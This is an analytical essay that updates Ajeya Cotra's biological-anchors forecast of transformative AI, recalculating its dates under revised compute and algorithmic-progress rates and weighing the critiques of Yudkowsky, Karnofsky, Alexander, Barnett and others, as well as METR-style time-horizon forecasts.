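The short-horizon anchor's median of 1e31 FLOP is 7.5 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute. Effective compute reaches that level around 2027 if it grows 10.7-fold a year, and around 2034 if it grows 3.6-fold. It reaches the medium-horizon anchor's median of 3e34 around 2031 at the faster rate and 2040 at the slower one, and the long-horizon anchor's median of 1e38 around 2034 and 2046, respectively.

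The medium-horizon dates are the closest to a headline forecast, because Cotra's overall median requirement falls within that band.

The next table shows how much the forecast depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. These new calculations start from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP in mid-2025 and convert it to 2020-algorithm FLOP at the rate in the first column. Physical compute then grows 3.6-fold a year, and algorithms keep improving at the first-column rate.

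| Algorithmic progress per year | Grok 4 in 2020-algorithm FLOP | Reaches 1e31 | Reaches 3e34 | Reaches 1e38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 1.9e27 | 2031 | 2036 | 2042 |
| 3-fold | 1.2e29 | 2027 | 2031 | 2034 |
| 6-fold | 3.9e30 | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
| 10-fold | 5e31 | Already passed | 2027 | 2030 |

Even with the lowest rate, the medium-horizon date is 2036, well before Cotra's 2052, because physical compute in the table keeps growing much faster after 2025 than she expected. Her algorithmic error explains most of the gap up to 2025, but a forecast that extends into the 2030s depends just as much on whether developers can keep scaling up.

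### What the simple version leaves out

Cotra assumes that algorithmic progress from the 2020 level is limited to about two orders of magnitude for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, three for the genome and medium-horizon anchors, four for the long-horizon anchor and five for the evolution anchor. She reasons that there is less room to reduce a requirement that is already low.

At 3-fold a year, algorithmic progress would have reached two orders of magnitude by 2024 and three by 2026, and it would reach four by 2028. If Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress apply, growth in physical compute has to make up the rest. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the short-horizon date moves from 2027 to 2030, the medium-horizon date from 2031 to 2034, and the long-horizon date from 2034 to 2039.

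The lower of the limits on algorithmic progress now look too strict, since improving 3-fold a year for five years comes to more than a factor of 100. But removing the limits altogether assumes that algorithms can improve by nearly seven orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2034. It would be better to raise the limits and show how the forecast dates change.

Investment can't keep growing at the present rate either. Epoch AI expects current trends to last until 2030. Cotra caps spending on a single training run at 1% of the largest economy's GDP, which was about $21 trillion in 2020. If GDP grows 3% a year, as she assumes, the cap rises from about $210 billion in 2020 to nearly $300 billion in 2030. If Grok 4 cost $490 million to train and costs rise 3.5-fold a year, a single run reaches the cap in the second half of 2030. After that, under her assumptions, spending can grow only as fast as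 GDP. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving at its recent rate, physical compute would then grow about 1.5-fold a year.

Chip production could slow growth even earlier. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, half as fast as the compute used in frontier training runs. Developers can use a larger share of the world's chips for one run or train for longer, but neither can continue indefinitely. However, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is still growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. Any slowdown would delay the long-horizon date much more than the short-horizon one, which is almost here at the faster rate.

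The re-run also treats each anchor as a single number, whereas Cotra used a wide distribution. Reaching 1e31 FLOP gives only about a 15% chance that somebody could afford to train a transformative model, because most of her distribution lies higher. Growth of 10.7-fold a year therefore moves her 15% date from 2036 to about 2027, and her 50% date to 2031 or slightly later.

The growth rates should have distributions as well. Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who thought Cotra's forecast was overconfident because it used fixed values for how fast compute prices fall and algorithms improve. In 2022, other values that looked reasonable would have moved the forecast later instead. Hadshar describes a tournament with 169 participants, about half of them "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. With the superforecasters' median inputs,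 Cotra's model gave a 35% chance of affordable TAI by 2070, compared with her own 46% by 2050. By 2023, new data had already shown that some of the tournament's forecasts were wrong.

### Adding RL and inference

The simplest way to add reasoning models is as a one-off gain. A factor of 10 makes every date about one year earlier at the fast growth rate and nearly two years earlier at the slow one. Counting only the factor of 3 that comes from training, without longer thinking, moves the dates by about 6 and 10 months, respectively. If a forecast had left out RL that used as much physical compute as pretraining, including it would move the dates by only about 4 months at the fast rate and 6 or 7 at the slow one.

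A one-off gain from reasoning training can be added to the 3-fold estimate of algorithmic progress, which covers pretraining up to 2023. Ho's 10-fold estimate already includes reasoning training, so the gain doesn't need to be added there.

Reasoning models may instead have changed the growth rate permanently. If they doubled the annual improvement in algorithms, the extra gain would be 0.3 orders of magnitude after one year and 0.6 after two, and it would exceed a one-off factor of 10 after about three years and four months.

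Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities provides some evidence for a lasting change. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. If each point took the same proportional increase in effective compute, growth in effective compute would have risen from 10.7-fold to roughly 250-fold a year. With physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year, algorithms would have to improve about 70-fold a year, which is more than the highest catch-up estimate.

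A more likely explanation is that part of the acceleration is temporary. RL compute started from almost nothing and could grow very quickly for a year or two, and reasoning models also use more inference compute on the tests. It would be reasonable to include a doubled rate of algorithmic progress as one scenario, but not to extrapolate the index.

Running costs require a different kind of change, because a larger training run doesn't by itself provide the chips to run the finished model. Davidson's model treats training and running as separate requirements. An update can do the same by calculating when a capable model could be trained and when it could be run affordably at the necessary scale, then using the later date as the forecast.

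The running date for automating AI research depends mainly on price. If prices keep falling at recent rates, even a model that starts at 100 times the price of a person would add only about one or two years to the training date. If the model is cheap enough from the start, the forecast is the same as the training date.

For TAI as Cotra defined it, chip supply matters more. At the token rates from AISI's tests, AI would need about 30 million to 500 million GPUs to do as much work as the American workforce of about 160 million people. The largest known data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, which are a reasonable match for the GPU in that calculation. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If a developer started with that data centre in late 2026 and expanded at one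 of those rates, it would have enough chips between 2029 and 2033.

The table combines these cases. All the dates are new calculations, not results from Cotra's spreadsheet, and they leave out any slowdown in investment and her limits on algorithmic progress. The first date in each cell is for effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year, and the second is for 3.6-fold growth. For the lasting change, the annual improvement in algorithms doubles from September 2024.

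| Case | Short horizon (1e31) | Medium horizon (3e34) | Long horizon (1e38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 2027 / 2034 | 2031 / 2040 | 2034 / 2046 |
| One-off tenfold gain | 2026 / 2032 | 2030 / 2038 | 2033 / 2044 |
| Lasting change | 2027 / 2030 | 2029 / 2034 | 2032 / 2039 |
| No gain, but enough chips for 160 million workers | 2029–2033 / 2034 | 2031–2033 / 2040 | 2034 / 2046 |

Chip supply delays the forecast date only if training becomes affordable quickly. At the fast growth rate, it delays the short-horizon date by two to six years and the medium-horizon date by up to two years. At the slow rate, it causes no delay because the chips are available before anyone can afford the training run.

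## Judging whether the revised forecast can be trusted

Correcting the growth rates moves Cotra's forecast from the 2050s to around 2030, close to the date many forecasters now expect for other reasons. That agreement is weak evidence for her method, because anyone can reach 2030 by adjusting one uncertain number. The forecast is more trustworthy if effective compute still predicts what models can do, now that developers use so much compute for RL and long reasoning.

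### Whether reasoning models changed the scaling relation

Scott Alexander thinks the method has held up well. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that AI has improved since 2020 mainly because developers used more compute, as Cotra expected, and that one can still express better methods as a multiple of compute. He attributes the forecast's late date to one input, algorithmic progress, and thinks that correcting it alone would have brought the forecast very close to current opinion. He also thinks the shift to inference was too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude.

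A critic on LessWrong, an online forum, replied that reasoning models had changed the scaling relation Cotra relied on. GPT-5 used perhaps two and a half times as much training compute as GPT-4, which on a logarithmic scale is a fifth of the usual hundredfold step, yet AI progress had sped up. Developers once increased the compute used to run a model mainly by making the model larger. Now they can also have it generate more tokens, so its abilities depend on two quantities that they can vary separately.

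Another participant in that discussion agreed that reasoning had provided about two years of progress almost for free, but expected little more from it because long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. Redwood Research explains that this limit applies to inference and not to training because a developer can spread the cost of training over every use of the model, but has to pay for inference on each task.

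High costs limit the use of long reasoning with any one model, but prices have fallen so fast that these costs would probably delay its use by a year or two rather than prevent it.

Alexander and his critic disagree mostly about whether reasoning models brought a one-off gain or faster growth. A tenfold gain is one order of magnitude out of twelve, so Alexander can reasonably ignore it. But if the annual improvement in algorithms has permanently doubled, the extra gain reaches three orders of magnitude in a decade, which is too much to ignore. If progress returns to its pre-2024 pace once RL compute can no longer grow faster than total training compute, Alexander was right.

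He is less convincing on the anchors. He argues that METR's results rule out the shortest horizons, since models can already do tasks that take people much longer than a few seconds. But he confuses METR's time horizon with the effective horizon H. The short-horizon anchor describes a brain-sized model that learns from quick feedback, and nobody has trained one. If anything, the results are evidence for short horizons, because models whose average training horizon is under a second can now do tasks that take people hours.

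The critic also rejected Alexander's defence that the high and low anchors cancel out. Suppose an economist predicts 2.5% growth next year, but also gives a 10% chance of total collapse and a 10% chance of an impossible boom, both for absurd reasons. The central estimate looks sensible, but a government would doubt the economist's judgement. Someone updating the forecast can avoid this problem by dropping the evolution anchor and defending the brain-sized model on its own.

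### Yudkowsky's objection to biological anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue with earlier forecasters and with Open Philanthropy. He argued that the arrival date of AGI depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know, and how much compute they need given what they know. In his view, available compute is easy to plot, but almost nobody knows anything about how much compute a given level of knowledge would require.

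One of his examples is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs 1e13 operations a second. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and human-level AI to follow from it. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008 without leading to human-level AI.

Yudkowsky compares computation with energy. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would expect human-level AI as soon as computers could draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, so he expects developers to find a method that "eats computing power in a different way" rather than use Cotra's with somewhat better algorithms.

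He also tested Cotra's allowance for algorithmic progress against history. Her halving time implies roughly a 50-fold improvement between 2006 and 2021, so researchers should have been able to match the AI of 2021 with 2006 methods and 50 times the compute. They could not have, because the neural networks of 2006 stopped improving beyond a few layers. The corrected rate of 3-fold a year raises the factor from 50 to 14 million, but 2006 methods could not have made use of the extra compute.

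This is a serious objection to using 2020-algorithm FLOP as a unit for the distant future. It matters less for the years since 2020, because researchers already had the transformer, which kept improving as they added compute. Alexander similarly says that no change since 2020 has been large enough to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected.

Yudkowsky, however, wrote that even a fairly small change, such as a mixture-of-experts design that worked well, would upset the calculation if it cut costs faster than Cotra assumed. He did not expect that design to succeed, but DeepSeek's models now use it, and reasoning training fits his description at least as well.

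Yudkowsky's other predictions are harder to score. He suspected that a GPT scaled up to the size of a brain would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Models have gone well past that, but developers added RL before anyone knew how far pretraining alone could go. He also gave few dates. Alexander's earlier review, *Biological Anchors* (2022), mentions only a not entirely serious even-odds bet on 2030 with the economist Bryan Caplan. Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's median was too late, but his argument doesn't provide a better estimate.

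### Bounding the date instead of predicting it

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answers Yudkowsky by quoting Cotra, who says that once somebody can afford one route to TAI, somebody will plausibly take that route or a cheaper one. On this reading, the calculation gives a soft upper limit on the date and does not assume that developers will use any particular method. Yudkowsky's cheaper route would bring TAI sooner, which is consistent with an upper limit.

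He also partly accepts the comparison with energy. He would take an energy-based forecast seriously if AI had improved steadily as its power use grew, and had shown insect-like abilities when it used about as much power as an insect. He thinks AI has followed that pattern with computation but not with energy.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky is almost certain that TAI will not come from one giant run of trial and error on very long tasks. He expects narrow systems to become broader and more useful until some combination of them automates enough research. He still uses the anchors to help decide which probabilities are defensible.

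| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33–90% |

An upper limit is valid only if the expensive route would succeed. Yudkowsky thought it probably would not, while Karnofsky thinks something close to the GPT design probably would, given enough compute and decades to invent better methods and build training environments.

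Karnofsky's estimate for 2060 relied partly on researchers having 40 years to collect data and overcome other obstacles. The revised forecast removes most of that time. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, it would reach the medium-horizon median in 2031 and even the evolution anchor's 1e41 FLOP in 2037. Cotra expected her model to overstate the probability of TAI in the very near term, because researchers would have so little time for this other work, and to understate it in the long term. A revised date of 2030 is therefore a weaker upper limit than 2060 was.

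Readers of Karnofsky's reply disagreed about how much this matters. One thought that suitable data and environments could easily be a bigger obstacle than compute. Another answered that a company paying $10 billion for a training run's compute could spend another $1 billion on 2,000 professionals, at $100,000 a year each for five years, to build environments and collect data. Anthropic has reportedly discussed spending that much on environments in a single year, so the money is available. But coding problems with tests are easier to buy than tasks whose results take months to judge.

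### Brains learn while they run

A reader of Cotra's original draft raised a different problem with the biological comparison. A language model's parameters stay fixed after training, whereas a brain keeps changing its connections, so a person's whole life resembles one long training run. The reader therefore compared evolution with the few choices researchers make about the learning algorithm before training starts, and guessed that researchers would need 10 to 100 full training runs to get those choices right.

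Taken literally, this greatly lowers the compute requirement. At Cotra's F of 1e16, a billion seconds of life takes 1e25 FLOP, so 10 to 100 lifetimes take 1e26 to 1e27. The genome anchor, which treats evolution as the training run, has a median of 3e33. By Epoch AI's estimate, Grok 4 took 5e26 FLOP to train, so at least one developer has already used an amount within the 10-to-100-lifetime range.

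Grok 4 is not transformative, so on this view AI still lacks a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, and counting FLOP cannot show when somebody will invent one. Cotra's lifetime anchor covers the same possibility, but it adds three orders of magnitude of compute and gets only 5% of the weight. That low weight makes sense as long as developers keep using current algorithms, which learn far more slowly than people do. The objection is a reason to think the forecast could fail suddenly, but it doesn't provide a better date.

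Reasoning models can use what they wrote earlier in a task, but they keep none of it in their parameters unless the developer trains them again. If models learned from their everyday work, the compute that serves customers would also be training compute. For OpenAI, that would multiply the compute in its final training runs by roughly ten, and separate budgets for training and inference would no longer make sense. Yudkowsky writes that in 1999 he expected AI to learn while thinking, and that a huge separate training phase seemed necessary only after deep learning became dominant.

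### Whether the forecast has failed

Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, uses Cotra's 30-year median as his main example of bad forecasting at Open Philanthropy. The forecaster Matthew Barnett replied that nobody has shown the forecast to be wrong. Cotra was predicting TAI, which she defined as AI that would make the world economy more than double within four years. Barnett still considers a median of about 2050 reasonable for TAI, and his own is around 2045.

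Cotra defines TAI by how fast the economy would grow if people used the software everywhere it was profitable, so TAI could have arrived even if adoption was slow. Current models still do not meet this definition, because they cannot reliably do most of the work people do, and there are not enough chips to run them in place of most workers.

Barnett is therefore right that the forecast has not failed, but nobody can check it before mid-century, so the fact that it has not failed by 2026 is little reason to trust it. The inputs are easier to check, and one of them was badly wrong. With the corrected growth rates, a training run becomes affordable in 2031 on the medium-horizon anchor. Someone who accepts those rates and also keeps Barnett's date of 2045 for rapid growth has to explain a gap of about 14 years, and a shortage of chips accounts for only a few of them.

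A debate between Barnett and Ege Erdil suggests what else might fill the gap. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett expected annual US economic growth to pass 5%, a much lower bar than TAI, in 10 to 15 years, while Erdil expected it to take 30 to 35 years or more. Erdil thought that common sense, acting as an agent and routine physical tasks would prove much harder than mathematics or coding. Agents have improved quickly since then, which weakens part of his case, but his argument about physical work still stands. Both men worked at Epoch AI at the time and presumably knew the same compute data, so most of their 20-year disagreement must come from something other than that data.

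Forecasters could also reach similar dates without anchors. In another reply to Yudkowsky, Ord described an exercise he ran at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017. Eight people plotted their beliefs about when human-level AI would arrive, and their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value, 2034, is closer to current opinion than Cotra's more elaborate estimate three years later.

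### Signs that the count no longer works

Effective compute should at least rank models correctly. GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 are a useful test because GPT-5 was the better model but took less compute to train. OpenAI released GPT-5 about half a year later, so its total should be adjusted upward for improvements in methods over that time. The table below compares this adjusted total with GPT-4.5's, which was at least 1e26 FLOP.

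| Credit for better methods | GPT-5's adjusted total | Above 1e26? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5e25 | No |
| 3-fold a year, from pretraining only | 8.7e25 | No |
| 10-fold a year, including reasoning training | 1.6e26 | Yes, narrowly |
| 3-fold a year, and a factor of 3 for reasoning training | 2.6e26 | Yes |

Effective compute ranks the models correctly only when it includes credit for reasoning training. Adding that credit once is fair, because reasoning training was a real advance and researchers measured its value on other models. But if every new generation needed another correction chosen after its release, effective compute would only describe results that forecasters already knew. A stricter test is to fix the conversion now and see whether it correctly ranks next year's models.

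Another warning sign is that the conversion factor differs widely between tasks. Epoch AI's estimates of the gain from reasoning training range from 1 to 100. Moving from one end of that range to the other shifts the forecast by about two years at the fast growth rate and nearly four at the slow one. If the range widens as RL grows, a single total will hide important differences between tasks, and separate forecasts would be better for checkable work, such as coding, and for work that depends on slow feedback.

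The forecast is also hard to trust if its date depends mainly on which conversion the forecaster picks. One can check this by running it with the lowest and highest defensible values while holding everything else fixed. A one-off tenfold gain moves the medium-horizon date by only one or two years, but changing the annual rate of algorithmic progress from 1.3-fold to 10-fold moves it by nine years, from 2036 to 2027. Some of the disagreement over that rate is about how much credit reasoning training deserves, so the forecast already partly has this problem. An update should give the whole range of dates, not just the middle one.

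### What forecasters use instead

Many forecasters now start from what models can do. The most common measure is METR's time horizon, which requires no assumption about the brain. To turn it into a date, a forecaster chooses a horizon long enough for some milestone and estimates how quickly horizons are doubling.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guesses that AI would start to improve itself in earnest at a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months, according to Astral Codex Ten. That could mean 120 to 520 working hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by February 2026. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months, the rate AISI found for hacking tasks, models would reach 120 hours in mid-2027 and 520 in spring 2028.

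That calculation is simpler than Cotra's but has large uncertainties of its own. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and starting from one end rather than the other shifts the result by about 17 months. A horizon measured on tidy software tasks may not carry over to real research, and nobody has shown that a few months is the right target.

Time horizons also depend on inference compute. METR usually compares agents by their scores at one fixed budget, and notes that such a score is less informative when an agent keeps improving at high budgets, as AISI's hacking agents did. A trend in time horizons is therefore only meaningful if evaluators hold the budget constant, or at least report how it changed.

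The AI Futures Project's model combines the two approaches, using time horizons to set a requirement that it still measures in effective compute. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had called for this kind of adaptation in response to Cotra's draft. He disagreed with her estimate of the requirement but thought everyone should start from her framework. He argued that even someone who believes data is the real obstacle could use it by entering a higher requirement and a different rate of improvement.

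Compute also matters to forecasts that don't include it. Time horizons have grown while developers were increasing training compute four- or fivefold a year, and extending the trend assumes that whatever drives it will continue. If spending on training reaches its ceiling around 2030, or chip production falls short sooner, horizons will probably grow more slowly too, and a forecaster who looks only at their past growth would not predict the slowdown.
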